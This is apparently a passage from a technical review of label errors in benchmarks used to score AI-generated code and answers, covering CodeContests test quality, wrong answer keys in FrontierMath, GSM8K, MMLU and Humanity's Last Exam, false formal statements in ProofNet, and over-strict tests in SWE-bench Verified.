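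In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to fix both causes. For each problem, a language model wrote a generator, a program that produces test inputs, including large ones and awkward special cases. The model also wrote a validator, which checks that each input obeys the problem's rules. If an input failed, the model received the validator's error message and corrected the generator.

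A third program, the checker, determines whether an output is acceptable. The checker matters because about a quarter of Codeforces problems accept more than one answer. Suppose the task is to put a list of jobs in an order that respects their dependencies. There can be too many valid orders to store, so the checker tests whether the submitted order respects every dependency. The validator rejects any input in which two jobs depend on each other, because no valid order exists.

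Only 67.1% of the 1.18 million generated tests in the original CodeContests passed the team's validators. The team then reran 1.72 million human submissions to 10,166 problems, using up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect submissions per problem. On more than 4,000 problems, the original tests had a high true negative rate only because they rejected nearly everything, accepting at most 10% of the correct submissions and rejecting at least 90% of the incorrect ones.

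The largest version of the new tests has about as many tests per problem as the original, but almost twice as many problems with both a true positive rate and a true negative rate of at least 90%. The smallest version has a quarter as many tests per problem and still has over 80% more such problems than the original. Most of the improvement therefore came from valid tests and proper checkers rather than from the number of tests.

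*Large Language Monkeys* found any failures on only 29% of problems, while Wang and colleagues found near-total failure on about 40%, but the two studies used different data. The first used the test portion of CodeContests, which consists entirely of problems newly collected from Codeforces. The second covered the whole dataset, including the much larger training portion, which also draws on older collections from several sites. The studies may also have compared outputs differently. A verifier benchmark built from the training portion could have far more false negative labels than one built from the test portion.

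### Different rates for the same tests

Wang and colleagues published histograms of the rates for individual problems, but no averages. Other studies have reported widely differing averages for the original CodeContests tests. One is *AutoCode* (Zhou and colleagues), whose figures are given earlier. Another, *CodeContests-O* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), used about 11 million submissions. A third, *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), used C++ submissions to 2,000 problems, half of which need a custom checker.

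| Study | True positive rate | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 53.7% | 92.3% |
| Cai and colleagues | 85.2% | 81.5% |
| Shi and colleagues, ordinary problems | 99.0% | 76.3% |
| Shi and colleagues, problems with a custom checker | 84.7% | 77.7% |

The histograms fit the first row best. If the tests for 4,000 of the 10,166 problems accept at most a tenth of correct submissions, the average true positive rate over problems can't exceed about 65%.

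Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how each team cleaned its data before measuring. Cai and colleagues kept a submission in the correct group only if it passed the sample tests in the problem statement. They also found that a custom checker raises the true positive rate of every dataset they compared. Shi and colleagues removed all invalid tests and used corrected checkers, so few of their correct programs were likely to fail.

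The true negative rate falls from 92% to about 76% as the true positive rate rises, probably because invalid tests and overly strict comparisons also reject wrong programs, and those rejections count as successes. Shi and colleagues call this a masking effect. They observed a small case of it in CodeContests+, where almost all tests were already valid. After they improved the validators, the true negative rate on problems with custom checkers fell from 82.18% to 82.08%. The effect could be much larger in the original CodeContests, where about a third of the generated tests were invalid, so a false positive rate of 7.7% may make the original tests look better at finding bugs than they are.

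Cai and colleagues also compared newer test sets on their pool. The largest version of CodeContests+ accepted 83.8% of correct submissions and rejected 89.4% of incorrect ones. HardTests, which aims at difficult cases, rejected a similar 89.2% of incorrect submissions but accepted only 68.1% of correct ones. After again removing invalid tests, Shi and colleagues found that HardTests accepted 98.3% of correct submissions on ordinary problems.

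Each extra test can expose a bug, but it can also reject a correct program by mistake. Going from the smallest to the largest version of CodeContests+ raised the true negative rate from 86.0% to 89.4% but lowered the true positive rate from 85.7% to 83.8%.

This makes it hard to interpret a score that falls when someone adds tests. In *OJBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the scores of all the models they examined this way fell as they used more of the tests for 232 contest problems. Their extra tests more likely caught wrong programs than rejected correct ones, because they used the organisers' own tests, removed problems where contestants' correct programs failed, and dropped problems that need a special checker.

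GPT-5 wrote the first tests for each problem in CodeContests-O. Cai and colleagues ran these tests on submissions with known verdicts, then showed the model which correct programs had failed and which incorrect ones had passed. The model revised its tests for up to three rounds. The final set accepted 89.4% of correct submissions and rejected 90.9% of incorrect ones.

These final figures are probably too high, because the team refined the tests on the same submissions it used to score them. But the first set of tests, written before any feedback, already scored 86.0% and 89.4%. The risk of overfitting therefore mainly concerns the gains from refinement, which were only about three points on one rate and one and a half on the other.

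Xie and colleagues raise the more basic objection that this loop treats the official verdict as the truth. If a new test exposes a real bug in a program that the contest site accepted, the loop treats the program as correct and has the model repair the test. The loop can therefore remove good tests because they are stricter than the official ones.

### Tests aimed at particular programs

On Codeforces, contestants can earn points by "hacking" each other's programs, which means finding a valid input on which an accepted program fails. Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Codehacks*, collected these attacks. Out of about a million attempts, 393,382 succeeded, and the dataset includes the 288,617 for which Codeforces shows the full input. They cover 5,578 problems. (Hort and Moonen call the broken programs "false negatives", because the tests failed to find the bug. In the terms used here, their labels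 are false positives.)

Most successful hacks in the dataset made the program produce a wrong answer, but between a fifth and a quarter made it exceed its time limit, so human-written tests also miss programs that are too slow. The dataset can't give an error rate for the original tests, because contestants choose which programs to attack and lose points for failed hacks.

*CodeHacker* automates this kind of attack. A language-model agent reads a program, runs small experiments to find a weakness, and writes code that generates an input to exploit it. Shi and colleagues added the successful attacks to CodeContests+ and called the result CodeContests++. The table compares the test sets, with all rates measured after invalid tests were removed. TACO is another large collection of programming problems.

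| Test set | Valid tests | Ordinary problems: true positive / true negative rate | Custom checker: true positive / true negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 71.4% | 99.0% / 76.3% | 84.7% / 77.7% |
| HardTests | 97.3% | 98.3% / 79.3% | 86.6% / 75.4% |
| TACO | 81.8% | 96.5% / 83.7% | 82.7% / 85.5% |
| CodeContests+ | 99.7% | 96.0% / 85.7% | 96.6% / 84.0% |
| CodeContests++ | 100% | 95.9% / 96.3% | 96.4% / 96.1% |

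The attacks caught about three-quarters of the wrong programs that CodeContests+ had accepted. But the true negative rate appears to include the same programs the agent targeted, which had passed the existing tests and failed the official ones. New programs with different bugs may pass more often. The tests themselves look sound, since experts inspected a random sample of 600 attacks and found that every one was a valid input that made its target program fail.

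In the original version of this table, an arrow marks a lower true positive rate as better. Shi and colleagues argue that stricter tests should reject some officially accepted programs, because those programs have undetected bugs. This is plausible, but someone has to inspect the rejected programs to confirm it, because rejecting a correct program lowers the rate by the same amount as rejecting a buggy one.

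Some of the errors were in the validators of CodeContests+. One problem allows memory blocks of size 1, but the validator excluded them, so no test could check for that case. This can produce false positive labels. Another problem limits friendships in a social network to 100,000, but the validator allowed about two million, enough to make a correct program run out of time and receive a false negative label. People had to write or repair the validator or checker for fewer than 5% of problems, mostly the hardest ones.

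Whether a program counts as wrong can also depend on how hard someone tries to break it. Some programs compare long strings by turning each into a short number (a hash). Two different strings can have the same hash, but ordinary tests almost never contain such a pair. The *CodeHacker* agent can calculate such a pair for a given program. Only about 0.4% of the submissions used hashing, and the agent broke all of them. A verifier that accepts such a program may be making a sensible prediction about normal inputs, but its verdict is scored as wrong under the stricter label.

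The new tests had only a modest effect on the scores of language models. DeepSeek V3.2's success rate fell from 83.3% to 81.6%, so the new tests rejected about 2% of its previously passing programs. The rate for Qwen3-32B without its reasoning mode fell from 51.0% to 47.5%, a loss of about 7% of its passing programs. A larger loss makes sense for the weaker model, because a smaller fraction of its programs was correct to begin with. Shi and colleagues also report that GPT-5-Mini overtook Gemini 3.0 Flash under the new tests. But Gemini had led by only 0.2 percentage points under the old tests, and GPT-5-Mini led by the same margin under the new ones, so the change is little evidence of which model is better.

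### Errors in the official verdicts

Studies that replay submissions treat the contest site's verdict as the truth, but that verdict also comes from a test suite, and even major contests occasionally use faulty tests. Wang and colleagues mention that one problem in the 2007 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest had an incorrect test.

The 2023 study *Who Judges the Judge* examined AtCoder's verdicts. According to Hort and Moonen, it ran 541,552 accepted programs for 939 problems on randomly generated tests. It found wrong accepted programs for 43.1% of the problems, or about 405, but the share of programs that were wrong is much smaller. The study's team later released 3,043 of the wrong programs, equal to 0.6% of those examined, as a dataset called TrickyBugs. The full number of wrong programs was larger.

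The 43.1% figure could be too high or too low. Xie and colleagues note that the study decided the expected output by majority vote and did not certify each finding, so some of the programs might be correct. But random tests also miss many bugs. In their own experiments on AtCoder, random tests caught about 11 percentage points fewer of the officially rejected programs than the official tests did.

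Their audit, which found the 589 buggy programs described earlier, used a stricter procedure. A coding agent wrote tests from the problem statement and one accepted program, without access to the official tests or the programs under audit. The team used the output that eight accepted programs agreed on as the expected output. A program counted as buggy only if it failed on an input that a separate validator had approved.

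One agent found the 589 wrong programs. Combining the results of five agents raised the total to 906, or 4.4% of the 20,375 accepted programs. No single agent found more than 597, so more agents would probably find more bugs. The team discarded another 1,094 programs because the validator showed that they had failed only on invalid inputs. Without that check, the reported number of wrong programs would have more than doubled. People reviewed 203 of the final cases and overturned none.

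The official tests were still the best single check. They rejected 1,136 wrong programs that the first agent's tests missed. The agents therefore complement the official tests, and a benchmark that replaced official tests with generated ones would lose some accuracy.

Xie and colleagues left slow programs out of their count because, they argue, nobody can tell whether the problem setter meant to allow a slow program that the site accepted. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), which does treat slowness as a failure, describes an agent called Arbiter that tried to break programs with full marks on problems from the USA Computing Olympiad. One program solved the main problem efficiently but then ran a loop whose length was the square of the size of the largest group of identical cows. Arbiter put all 200,000 cows in one group, which meant 40 billion steps, and the program ran out of time. A second program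 gave a wrong answer. Two examples are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that a program with a perfect official score can still be too slow or incorrect.

Mistakes in official verdicts limit how well replay can measure good tests. On the AtCoder sample, a perfect test suite would reject at least the 906 accepted programs that are buggy, so its measured true positive rate would be at most 95.6%, even though it never rejected a correct program. The roughly 96% that Shi and colleagues report for CodeContests++ might reflect bugs in accepted programs, rejections of correct programs, or both. We can't tell which from the AtCoder figure, because their submissions come from a different site.

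### Human mistakes and model mistakes

Replay is also limited because it measures how well tests catch human mistakes. Verifier benchmarks usually contain programs written by language models, whose mistakes may be easier or harder to catch.

The AlphaCode results suggest that tests can reject a model's wrong programs far more reliably than those of human contestants. About 99% of AlphaCode's samples failed even the example tests in the problem statement, so on average no more than about 1% could have been correct. If the full tests had passed 7.7% of the wrong samples, the rate that Zhou and colleagues measured on human submissions, at least 88% of the passing programs would have been wrong. The AlphaCode team found that only 4% were. This is not surprising, since a small model produces many hopelessly wrong programs, while people tend to submit programs that nearly work.

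Stronger models' mistakes are probably more like people's. Xie and colleagues collected 1,964 attempts by language models at 41 Codeforces problems from 2026. Of these, 596 passed the sample tests, but at least 63 of those had logic bugs. Tests made with the CodeContests+ method caught 81% of the 63, and tests written by a coding agent caught 95%. Both figures are relative, because the 63 include only bugs that at least one of the compared methods found.

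The quality of the tests also depends on which model writes them. In another experiment, with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the CodeContests+ method missed 59% of 62 buggy programs on average. The programs were different, so this result can't be compared directly with the 81%. Still, a benchmark built with a known test-generation method may not match that method's published error rates.

Another risk is that the expected outputs are wrong, which can happen when models supply them too. In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) created new training problems and had several models solve each one. They used the most common output for each test input as the expected output. With eight solutions per problem, this gave the right output 94.7% of the time on problems from TACO. In a human audit of 150 of the synthetic problems, the accuracy was 87.3%.

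Even a small rate of errors in the expected outputs matters, because a program usually has to pass every test. If 5.3% of expected outputs were wrong, independently of one another, only about a third of 20-test suites would contain no error, and a correct program would fail the other two-thirds. In practice, errors will cluster in difficult or ambiguous problems, so fewer suites will be affected. But when the expected outputs in a suite share a mistake, the tests can also accept wrong programs that make the same mistake.

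Xie and colleagues saw models share mistakes in this way when they checked expected outputs from human solutions against a vote by language models. In 15 of 1,795 cases, more models agreed on a different answer than on the expected one, and the models' answer was wrong all 15 times. These errors make up under 1% of cases, but they are the ones that a verifier based on a similar model is most likely to repeat, and labels from such a vote would count its wrong verdicts as correct.

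### What a verifier benchmark inherits

A benchmark built on the original CodeContests tests inherits both kinds of label error. On problems where the tests reject almost every correct program, nearly all candidates get the label "incorrect", so a good verifier appears to have a high false positive rate. In best-of-N selection, such a problem looks almost impossible to solve. Meanwhile, programs that give the right outputs but use a much too slow algorithm get the label "correct", at least if they resemble AlphaCode's programs.

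Removing the invalid tests and adding checkers corrects many false negative labels, but many false positives remain. The next table uses the rates that Shi and colleagues measured on ordinary problems. Each cell gives the share of "correct" labels that are wrong, followed by the AUC that would be measured for a verifier with a true AUC of 0.95 if its errors were unrelated to those of the tests.

| Tests | Half of candidates correct | One in ten correct |
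|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, valid tests only | 19%, 0.86 | 68%, 0.64 |
| CodeContests+ | 13%, 0.87 | 57%, 0.69 |
| CodeContests++ | 4%, 0.91 | 26%, 0.83 |

These figures assume that the official verdicts are right and that the candidate programs contain the same sorts of mistakes as human contestants' programs. The labels would be much more accurate than the table suggests for a weak model whose failures are mostly obvious, but they could be about as inaccurate as the table suggests, or worse, for a strong model that solves most easy problems and fails subtly on hard ones.

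CodeContests+ reports both rates for every problem, so a benchmark builder can keep only the problems where both are above 90%, as its developers did for one subset. This removes the problems with the worst tests, but it also favors tests that agree with the official verdicts. CodeContests-O favors agreement even more strongly, because its developers adjusted the tests to match those verdicts. If an accepted program has a bug that the contest site missed, tests selected or adjusted in this way are more likely to miss it too.

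CodeContests++ should have the fewest false positive labels of the CodeContests family, at least for bugs like those its agent attacked. A verifier that finds bugs by similar methods may benefit unfairly, because the tests will tend to catch and miss the same bugs it does. The agent's success rate can also depend heavily on the underlying model. DeepSeek V3.2 broke 65% of its target programs, and the same model without reasoning broke 24%.

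Official tests, such as those in *OJBench*, avoid most of the invalid inputs but still pass some wrong programs. The 4.4% from AtCoder is a minimum for human submissions on a different site, so it does not apply to a model's candidates. *OJBench* also leaves out every problem that needs a special checker, so a verifier's score on it does not measure whether the verifier can recognise an unusual but correct answer.

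## Expert re-examination of answer keys

To check an answer key, someone has to solve the problem again, which can take an expert hours or days on the hardest benchmarks, whereas researchers can check a test suite by running old submissions through it.

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished maths problems that the research group Epoch AI collected from professional mathematicians. Each answer is a large number or a complicated mathematical object, and a script compares a candidate's answer with the key. At the launch, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem, but that second reviews of a random subsample still found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. They considered this comparable to the error rates of other major benchmarks.

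The rate later turned out to be far higher. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. A month later, after a human review, Epoch released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The changelog counts break down as follows.

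| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

The share of problems found faulty probably rose from 5% to 42% partly because the early reviewers missed many errors. It is easy to miss a wrong step when reading a written solution, and language models couldn't help in 2024 because none could solve more than 2% of the problems. By 2026 a model could often work out its own answer and compare it with the key. The set also grew after the first reviews, and the later review may have used a stricter standard. Chance in the early subsample can't explain the jump. If 42% of problems had been faulty, even a random sample of just 20 would have had only about a 3 in 10,000 chance of containing at most one faulty problem.

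The 42% may include corrections that changed a problem's wording but not its answer, so the share of wrong keys may be lower. Similarly, a revision of the olympiad collection Omni-MATH edited 14.6% of its problems, partly so that they would display properly and be easier to grade.

Wrong keys, like overly strict graders, distort a verifier's score more when the models are better. Suppose that a third of the keys are wrong and that no answer matches a wrong key by accident, which is realistic for answers this hard to guess. If a model solves 2% of the problems, under 1% of its answers labelled incorrect are actually right. If it solves half the problems, a sixth of its answers are right but labelled incorrect, and these make up a quarter of all its answers labelled incorrect. A perfect verifier would accept them and so appear to have a false positive rate of 25%.

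The wrong keys would also lower the models' own scores. The better model would score 33% instead of 50%, and a perfect model would score 67%. If wrong keys were equally common among the problems each model can solve, correcting them would multiply every score by 1.5 and leave the ranking unchanged. The ranking could change if one model was especially good at the kinds of problems that had wrong keys.

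### One wrong key among 128 problems

The GSM8K problem that Llama-3-70B-Instruct never "solved" in 10,000 attempts is a simpler case, because anyone can check the answer. In the problem, a man bets on three horse races. He loses $5 on the first, wins $1 more than twice that amount on the second, and loses 1.5 times his winnings on the third. The task is to find his average loss per race.

He loses $5 on the first race, wins $11 on the second and loses $16.50 on the third, so he is down $10.50 overall, or $3.50 per race. The solution stored with the problem correctly calculates the $11 win, but then multiplies $10 instead of $11 by 1.5 to get the third loss. This makes the third loss $15 and the average loss $3. None of the model's attempts gave that answer.

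*Large Language Monkeys* sampled 10,000 attempts at each of 128 problems. To see how this one key would affect a verifier's score across all those attempts, suppose 80% of the attempts at the racing problem give $3.50 and 90% of the attempts at the other 127 problems are right. Verifier X from the earlier example accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones.

| | Labelled incorrect | Accepted by X | Measured false positive rate |
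|---|---|---|---|
| Other 127 problems | 127,000 | 6,350 | 5.0% |
| Racing problem | 10,000 | 7,700 | 77.0% |
| All 128 problems | 137,000 | 14,050 | 10.3% |

A single wrong key doubles X's measured false positive rate. Even a perfect verifier would have a measured rate of 5.8%, because the 8,000 right answers to the racing problem are labelled incorrect and would count as its only false positives. If X rejected every attempt at that problem, including the right ones, its measured rate would be 4.6%, lower than the perfect verifier's.

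The other problems have few wrong answers, so this one accounts for 7% of all candidates labelled incorrect. Averaging the rate over problems instead of pooling all candidates would limit this problem's effect and give X an average of 5.6%.

Other scores don't change. No attempt at the racing problem is labelled correct, so the problem has no effect on the measured true positive rate. In best-of-N selection, every verifier fails the problem and it doesn't count towards the ceiling, so the gap between a verifier and the ceiling stays the same.

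Some verifier benchmarks would automatically leave this problem out, because they take equal numbers of correct and incorrect candidates for each question. But this balancing makes the labels less accurate if even a few candidates match a wrong key. In the pens example, 90 candidates give the true answer, four give the key's answer and six give something else. The four labelled correct are all wrong, and 90 of the 96 labelled incorrect are right, so a benchmark that takes one of each will nearly always have both labels backwards.

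### Two reviews of MMLU

MMLU is a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects that students gathered from free online sources. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) describes faults that range from copying mistakes, where the source gives B as the answer but MMLU lists C, to questions that lack necessary context. The study's team rechecked 5,700 questions by hand and released the results as MMLU-Redux. It estimated that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain an error, and it found errors in 57% of the virology questions it checked.

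The team chose questions without regard to how models had answered them, so its error rate should apply to the whole benchmark, at least for the errors that reviewers could see. But the average is a poor estimate for any one subject. Anyone testing a medical verifier on the virology questions, for example, would be using mostly unreliable labels.

Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used models' answers to select questions for re-examination. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), their preprint of 1 December 2026 compared the answers of twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 questions. On 69 of these, all twelve models gave the same answer, which differed from the key.

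The researchers could settle 63 of the 69 disputes, and the answer key was wrong in all 63. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of them. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and the experts chose a third answer for the other. MMLU-Redux had already accounted for 34 of the 63 errors, and 29 were new.

One disputed question is what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. The answer in the key is that both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. The models are right, because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

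Unanimous disagreement was thus very good evidence of a wrong key, but most wrong keys did not produce it. MMLU-Redux had corrected the keys of 85 of the 5,406 questions, and the twelve models unanimously disagreed with the original key on only 34 of those. On the other 51, either the models disagreed among themselves or at least one gave the key's wrong answer.

The second possibility matters more for verifiers, because a verifier built on a similar model may make the same mistake as the key and be marked correct. A benchmark builder who fixes only the unanimous cases will leave many of these wrong keys in place.

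The two reviews' rates are closer than they look. MMLU-Redux's 6.49% includes unclear and badly formed questions as well as wrong keys. The 85 corrected keys are 1.6% of the 5,406 questions, and adding the 29 new ones brings the total to 2.1%. This total is a minimum because both reviews could have missed the same errors.

### Rates among questions that models fail

The key was wrong on 91% of the 69 disputed MMLU questions. The share of wrong keys across all of MMLU could be far lower, even below 10%, because the researchers noticed these questions through disagreement, and disputed questions are more likely to have wrong keys.

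The size of this selection effect is easy to calculate. Let q be the share of questions with a wrong key, g the chance that a question with a wrong key gets flagged, and h the chance that a question with a right key gets flagged. Then

share of flagged questions with a wrong key = qg / [qg + (1 − q)h].

Suppose that 3% of keys are wrong and that the screen flags 40% of them, as unanimous disagreement did for the 85 known errors. If models fail 10% of the questions with correct keys, only 11% of the flagged questions have a wrong key. If better models fail 2% of those questions, the share rises to 38%, and if they fail 0.2%, it rises to 86%. As models improve, the error rate found in audits of the questions they fail will therefore rise, even if the keys stay the same.

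*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) is a good test of this because it checked groups of questions that differed in difficulty. The study gave twelve models 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, then audited the answer keys for three groups of questions, and a second review confirmed or dropped its flags. No clinician took part in the audit, so a confirmed flag is weaker evidence than a doctor's flag. The auditor may also make the same mistakes as the twelve models.

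In 2025 a group at MIT released "platinum" versions of several older benchmarks, including GSM8K, that were meant to contain very few errors. The group ran several leading models on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions and manually inspected the 219 on which at least one model disagreed with the answer key. It removed 110 of these, mostly because they were ambiguous or badly written, corrected the answers to 10 and left the other 99 unchanged.

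The table shows how much the rate of faulty questions among those inspected can differ from the rate for the whole benchmark. The last column divides the number of faulty questions found by the total number of questions in the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Why the questions were chosen | Faulty among those checked | Faulty as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Twelve models agreed on another answer | 63 of 69 (91%) | 1.2% |
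| GSM8K | At least one model disagreed with the key | 120 of 219 (55%) | 9.1% |
| Medical | All twelve models missed them | 65 of 107 (61%) | 2.1% |
| Medical | The four leading models disagreed | 60 of 445 (13%) | 2.0% |
| Medical | All twelve models got them right | 0 of 60 | 0% |

MMLU has the highest rate in the third column, and GSM8K has the highest in the fourth. The MMLU screen was so narrow that nearly every question it flagged had an error. The GSM8K screen was broad and found many more errors, but it also flagged many sound questions.

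Each figure in the last column is a minimum, since nobody checked the remaining questions. A check of 60 medical questions that all twelve models answered correctly found no faulty keys, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. All twelve models answered 1,448 questions correctly, so up to about 70 of those could still have faulty keys. For that to happen, every model would have to give the same wrong answer as the key, which is unlikely for most questions but quite possible if the models saw the benchmark during training.

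Nananukul and Kejriwal asked a veterinarian to review 50 verdicts that a grading model had given on free-text answers. The verdicts were not chosen by difficulty. The veterinarian flagged two answer keys as possibly wrong, a rate of 4% (confidence interval about 1% to 13%), which is consistent with the figures above.

A benchmark's overall error rate can't be used directly as its rate of wrong labels, because it includes other kinds of fault. Of the 125 faulty medical questions, the audit classed 22 keys as wrong and three as outdated. Another answer was also acceptable in 37 cases, and the question was ambiguous in 63. In GSM8K, only 10 of the 120 faults were wrong keys that could simply be corrected. That is 0.8% of the test set, the same rate as the one in 128 that *Large Language Monkeys* found. On an ambiguous question, the label is wrong only for candidate answers based on a different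 reasonable interpretation.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that failure screens also raise the share of label errors among the items selected from vision benchmarks. In VQA v2, ten people answered each question about a picture. For one question that every model failed, the official answer was "photoshop", which only one of the ten people had given.

When every model misses a question, the key may be wrong, but the question may also just be hard. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on 73 multiple-choice questions from statistics exams and inspected every question that at most one model answered correctly. It found two wrong keys, both in the same high-school exam. One key listed three sampling methods in the wrong order. The other questions with very low scores were difficult, depended on an image, or referred to another question that the models could not see.

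### Humanity's Last Exam

The selection effect can also arise while a benchmark is being built. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many academic fields, includes only questions that leading models had failed. A question with a wrong key almost always passes this filter, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. If 3% of submitted questions have wrong keys and models fail 30% of the sound ones, the filter alone raises the share of wrong keys to about 9%. Expert reviewers then have to find the wrong keys among questions that few people can answer.

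In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed errors when it tested an agent on the exam's chemistry and biology questions. It estimated that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the answers to the text-only questions in those fields. In response, the exam's creators ran their own expert checks, put the error rate at 18%, and revised their paper.

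Part of the gap probably comes from what each side counted as an error. One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the key is oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists have made only a handful of atoms. Someone who defines noble gases by their column in the periodic table could defend this answer. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably not a gas and would not behave like a noble gas. A verifier that rejects "oganesson" is marked wrong, even though there are reasonable grounds for rejecting it.

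Both figures are for a part of the exam that attracted attention because of its errors, so neither should be applied to other parts, such as the maths questions. Another team later used experts and language models to review all 2,500 questions. It approved 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 (46%), and did not certify the other 689. Its standard was stricter, since it examined the wording of each problem as well as the final answer. Even so, the creators' 18% looks like a low estimate of the share of questions with a fault that could affect a label.

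### Formal statements that are false

Labels in formal mathematics can be wrong even though a program such as Lean can check every step of a proof. Lean checks the proof against a formal statement, which serves as a kind of answer key, and a person or model can make mistakes when translating that statement from ordinary mathematical language.

*Ground False* audited 367 formal statements in ProofNet, a benchmark of university-level mathematics. It found that 104 of them (28%) were mathematically false and another 100 were not false but differed in meaning from the original. The team used Lean to test whether statements could be proved, a language model to judge whether they matched the original, and people to review the results. The rates describe all 367 statements, not only those that models had failed to prove.

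A small omission can make a statement false. For example, every continuous function on the closed interval from 0 to 1 reaches a maximum value. If the translation leaves out the endpoints, the claim becomes false, because f(x) = x approaches 1 without reaching it.

When candidates are proofs of the formal statement, Lean rejects every candidate for a false statement because no valid proof exists. Those labels are correct, but the unprovable statements prevent any prover from scoring above 72% on the original benchmark. A translation that is unfaithful but provable is riskier, because a candidate can be labeled "correct" for proving something easier than the original theorem.

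If the candidates are translations and the label records whether a candidate is logically equivalent to the stored translation, a wrong stored translation causes errors similar to those from any other wrong key. *Ground False* reports that scoring against wrong keys makes the gaps between models look smaller, partly because some models agree with a wrong key by coincidence.

The same audit procedure found that the share of unfaithful statements ranged from 4.8% to 60.0% across six other formal benchmarks. The paper attributes the differences mainly to how carefully the builders curated each benchmark. The rate in one formal benchmark is therefore weak evidence of the rate in another.

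### Hard questions and strong verifiers

A comparison between two good verifiers is decided by the candidate answers on which they disagree, and these tend to come from hard questions. Hard questions are also more likely to have faulty keys. In the medical audit, at least 4% of all questions had a faulty key, but the rate was 13% among questions on which the leading models disagreed and 61% among questions that every model missed.

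Suppose that verifiers A and B disagree on 100 candidates, and A is right on 60 of them. A's true lead is 20 candidates. If a share d of the labels on these candidates is wrong, and the wrong labels are unrelated to which verifier is right, then

measured lead = (1 − 2d) × true lead.

A's lead shrinks to about 15 points with 13% of the labels wrong and disappears with 50% wrong. With 61% wrong, B appears to lead by about four points. The medical figures are percentages of questions, including ambiguous ones, so the share of wrong labels would usually be lower. But a researcher who builds a "hard" test set by keeping only the questions that models fail could get close to 50% wrong labels, where A and B score the same.

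Questions that every model misses cannot change the ranking of the models, as Nananukul and Kejriwal point out, because they lower every score equally. But they can change the ranking of verifiers. On 94 of the 107 questions that all twelve models missed, at least eight models agreed on the same answer. In 45 of these cases, the audit's reviewer chose that answer too. If the reviewer was right, a verifier benchmark made from the twelve models' answers would contain at least 360 false negative labels on these 45 questions alone, and it would penalise verifiers that recognised the right answer.

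Correcting the keys does not always change a ranking. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed all 125 faulty questions, the order of the twelve models stayed essentially the same. Except for a few at the top, the models' scores had been far apart, and all twelve had missed 65 of the removed questions.

On GSM8K, where strong models scored close to the maximum, correction made a much larger difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using extended reasoning, and the older Llama 3.1 405B each made 45 errors on the original test set, so they appeared equally good. On the corrected platinum version, Llama made 17 errors and Claude made two.

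## Expert reviews of the tests for software repair tasks

A software bug can have many acceptable fixes, whereas a maths problem usually has one right answer. Reviewers checking the labels for a repair task therefore have to judge whether its tests would accept every reasonable fix and reject every bad one.

SWE-bench builds each task from a bug report or feature request (an "issue") that an open-source Python project has already resolved. The human-written fix came in a pull request, a proposed code change that also added or edited tests. A model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch, a set of edits to that code. The benchmark then runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the human fix. Pass-to-pass tests pass before and after the fix, and catch patches that break something else. A patch gets the label "correct" only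 if it passes every test in both groups.

Before adding a software repair task to a dataset, the dataset's builders check that the human fix passes the tests and the original code fails them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, point out that this check does not show that every correct patch will pass or that every incorrect patch will fail. The developers wrote the tests to confirm one fix, and they already knew its function names, error messages and return values.

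### OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Verified

In 2024 OpenAI tried to remove the unfair tasks from SWE-bench. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a later review of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each task independently, and another team rechecked every fault they flagged.

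| Main fault | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests enforce details of one implementation | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check behaviour the issue does not mention | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% |
| Any material fault | 82 | 59.4% |

The 82 faulty tasks are about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. This is a minimum, because the review did not cover 362 of them. The 59.4% fault rate among the 138 reviewed tasks doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that its model often failed, as Wu, Feng and colleagues point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026).

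One of the over-strict cases comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task is to make pylint's diagram generator read type hints, so that diagrams show each variable's type. The human fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name, but that name doesn't appear in the issue. If a patch does the same job with a differently named function, the import fails and none of the tests in that file can run.

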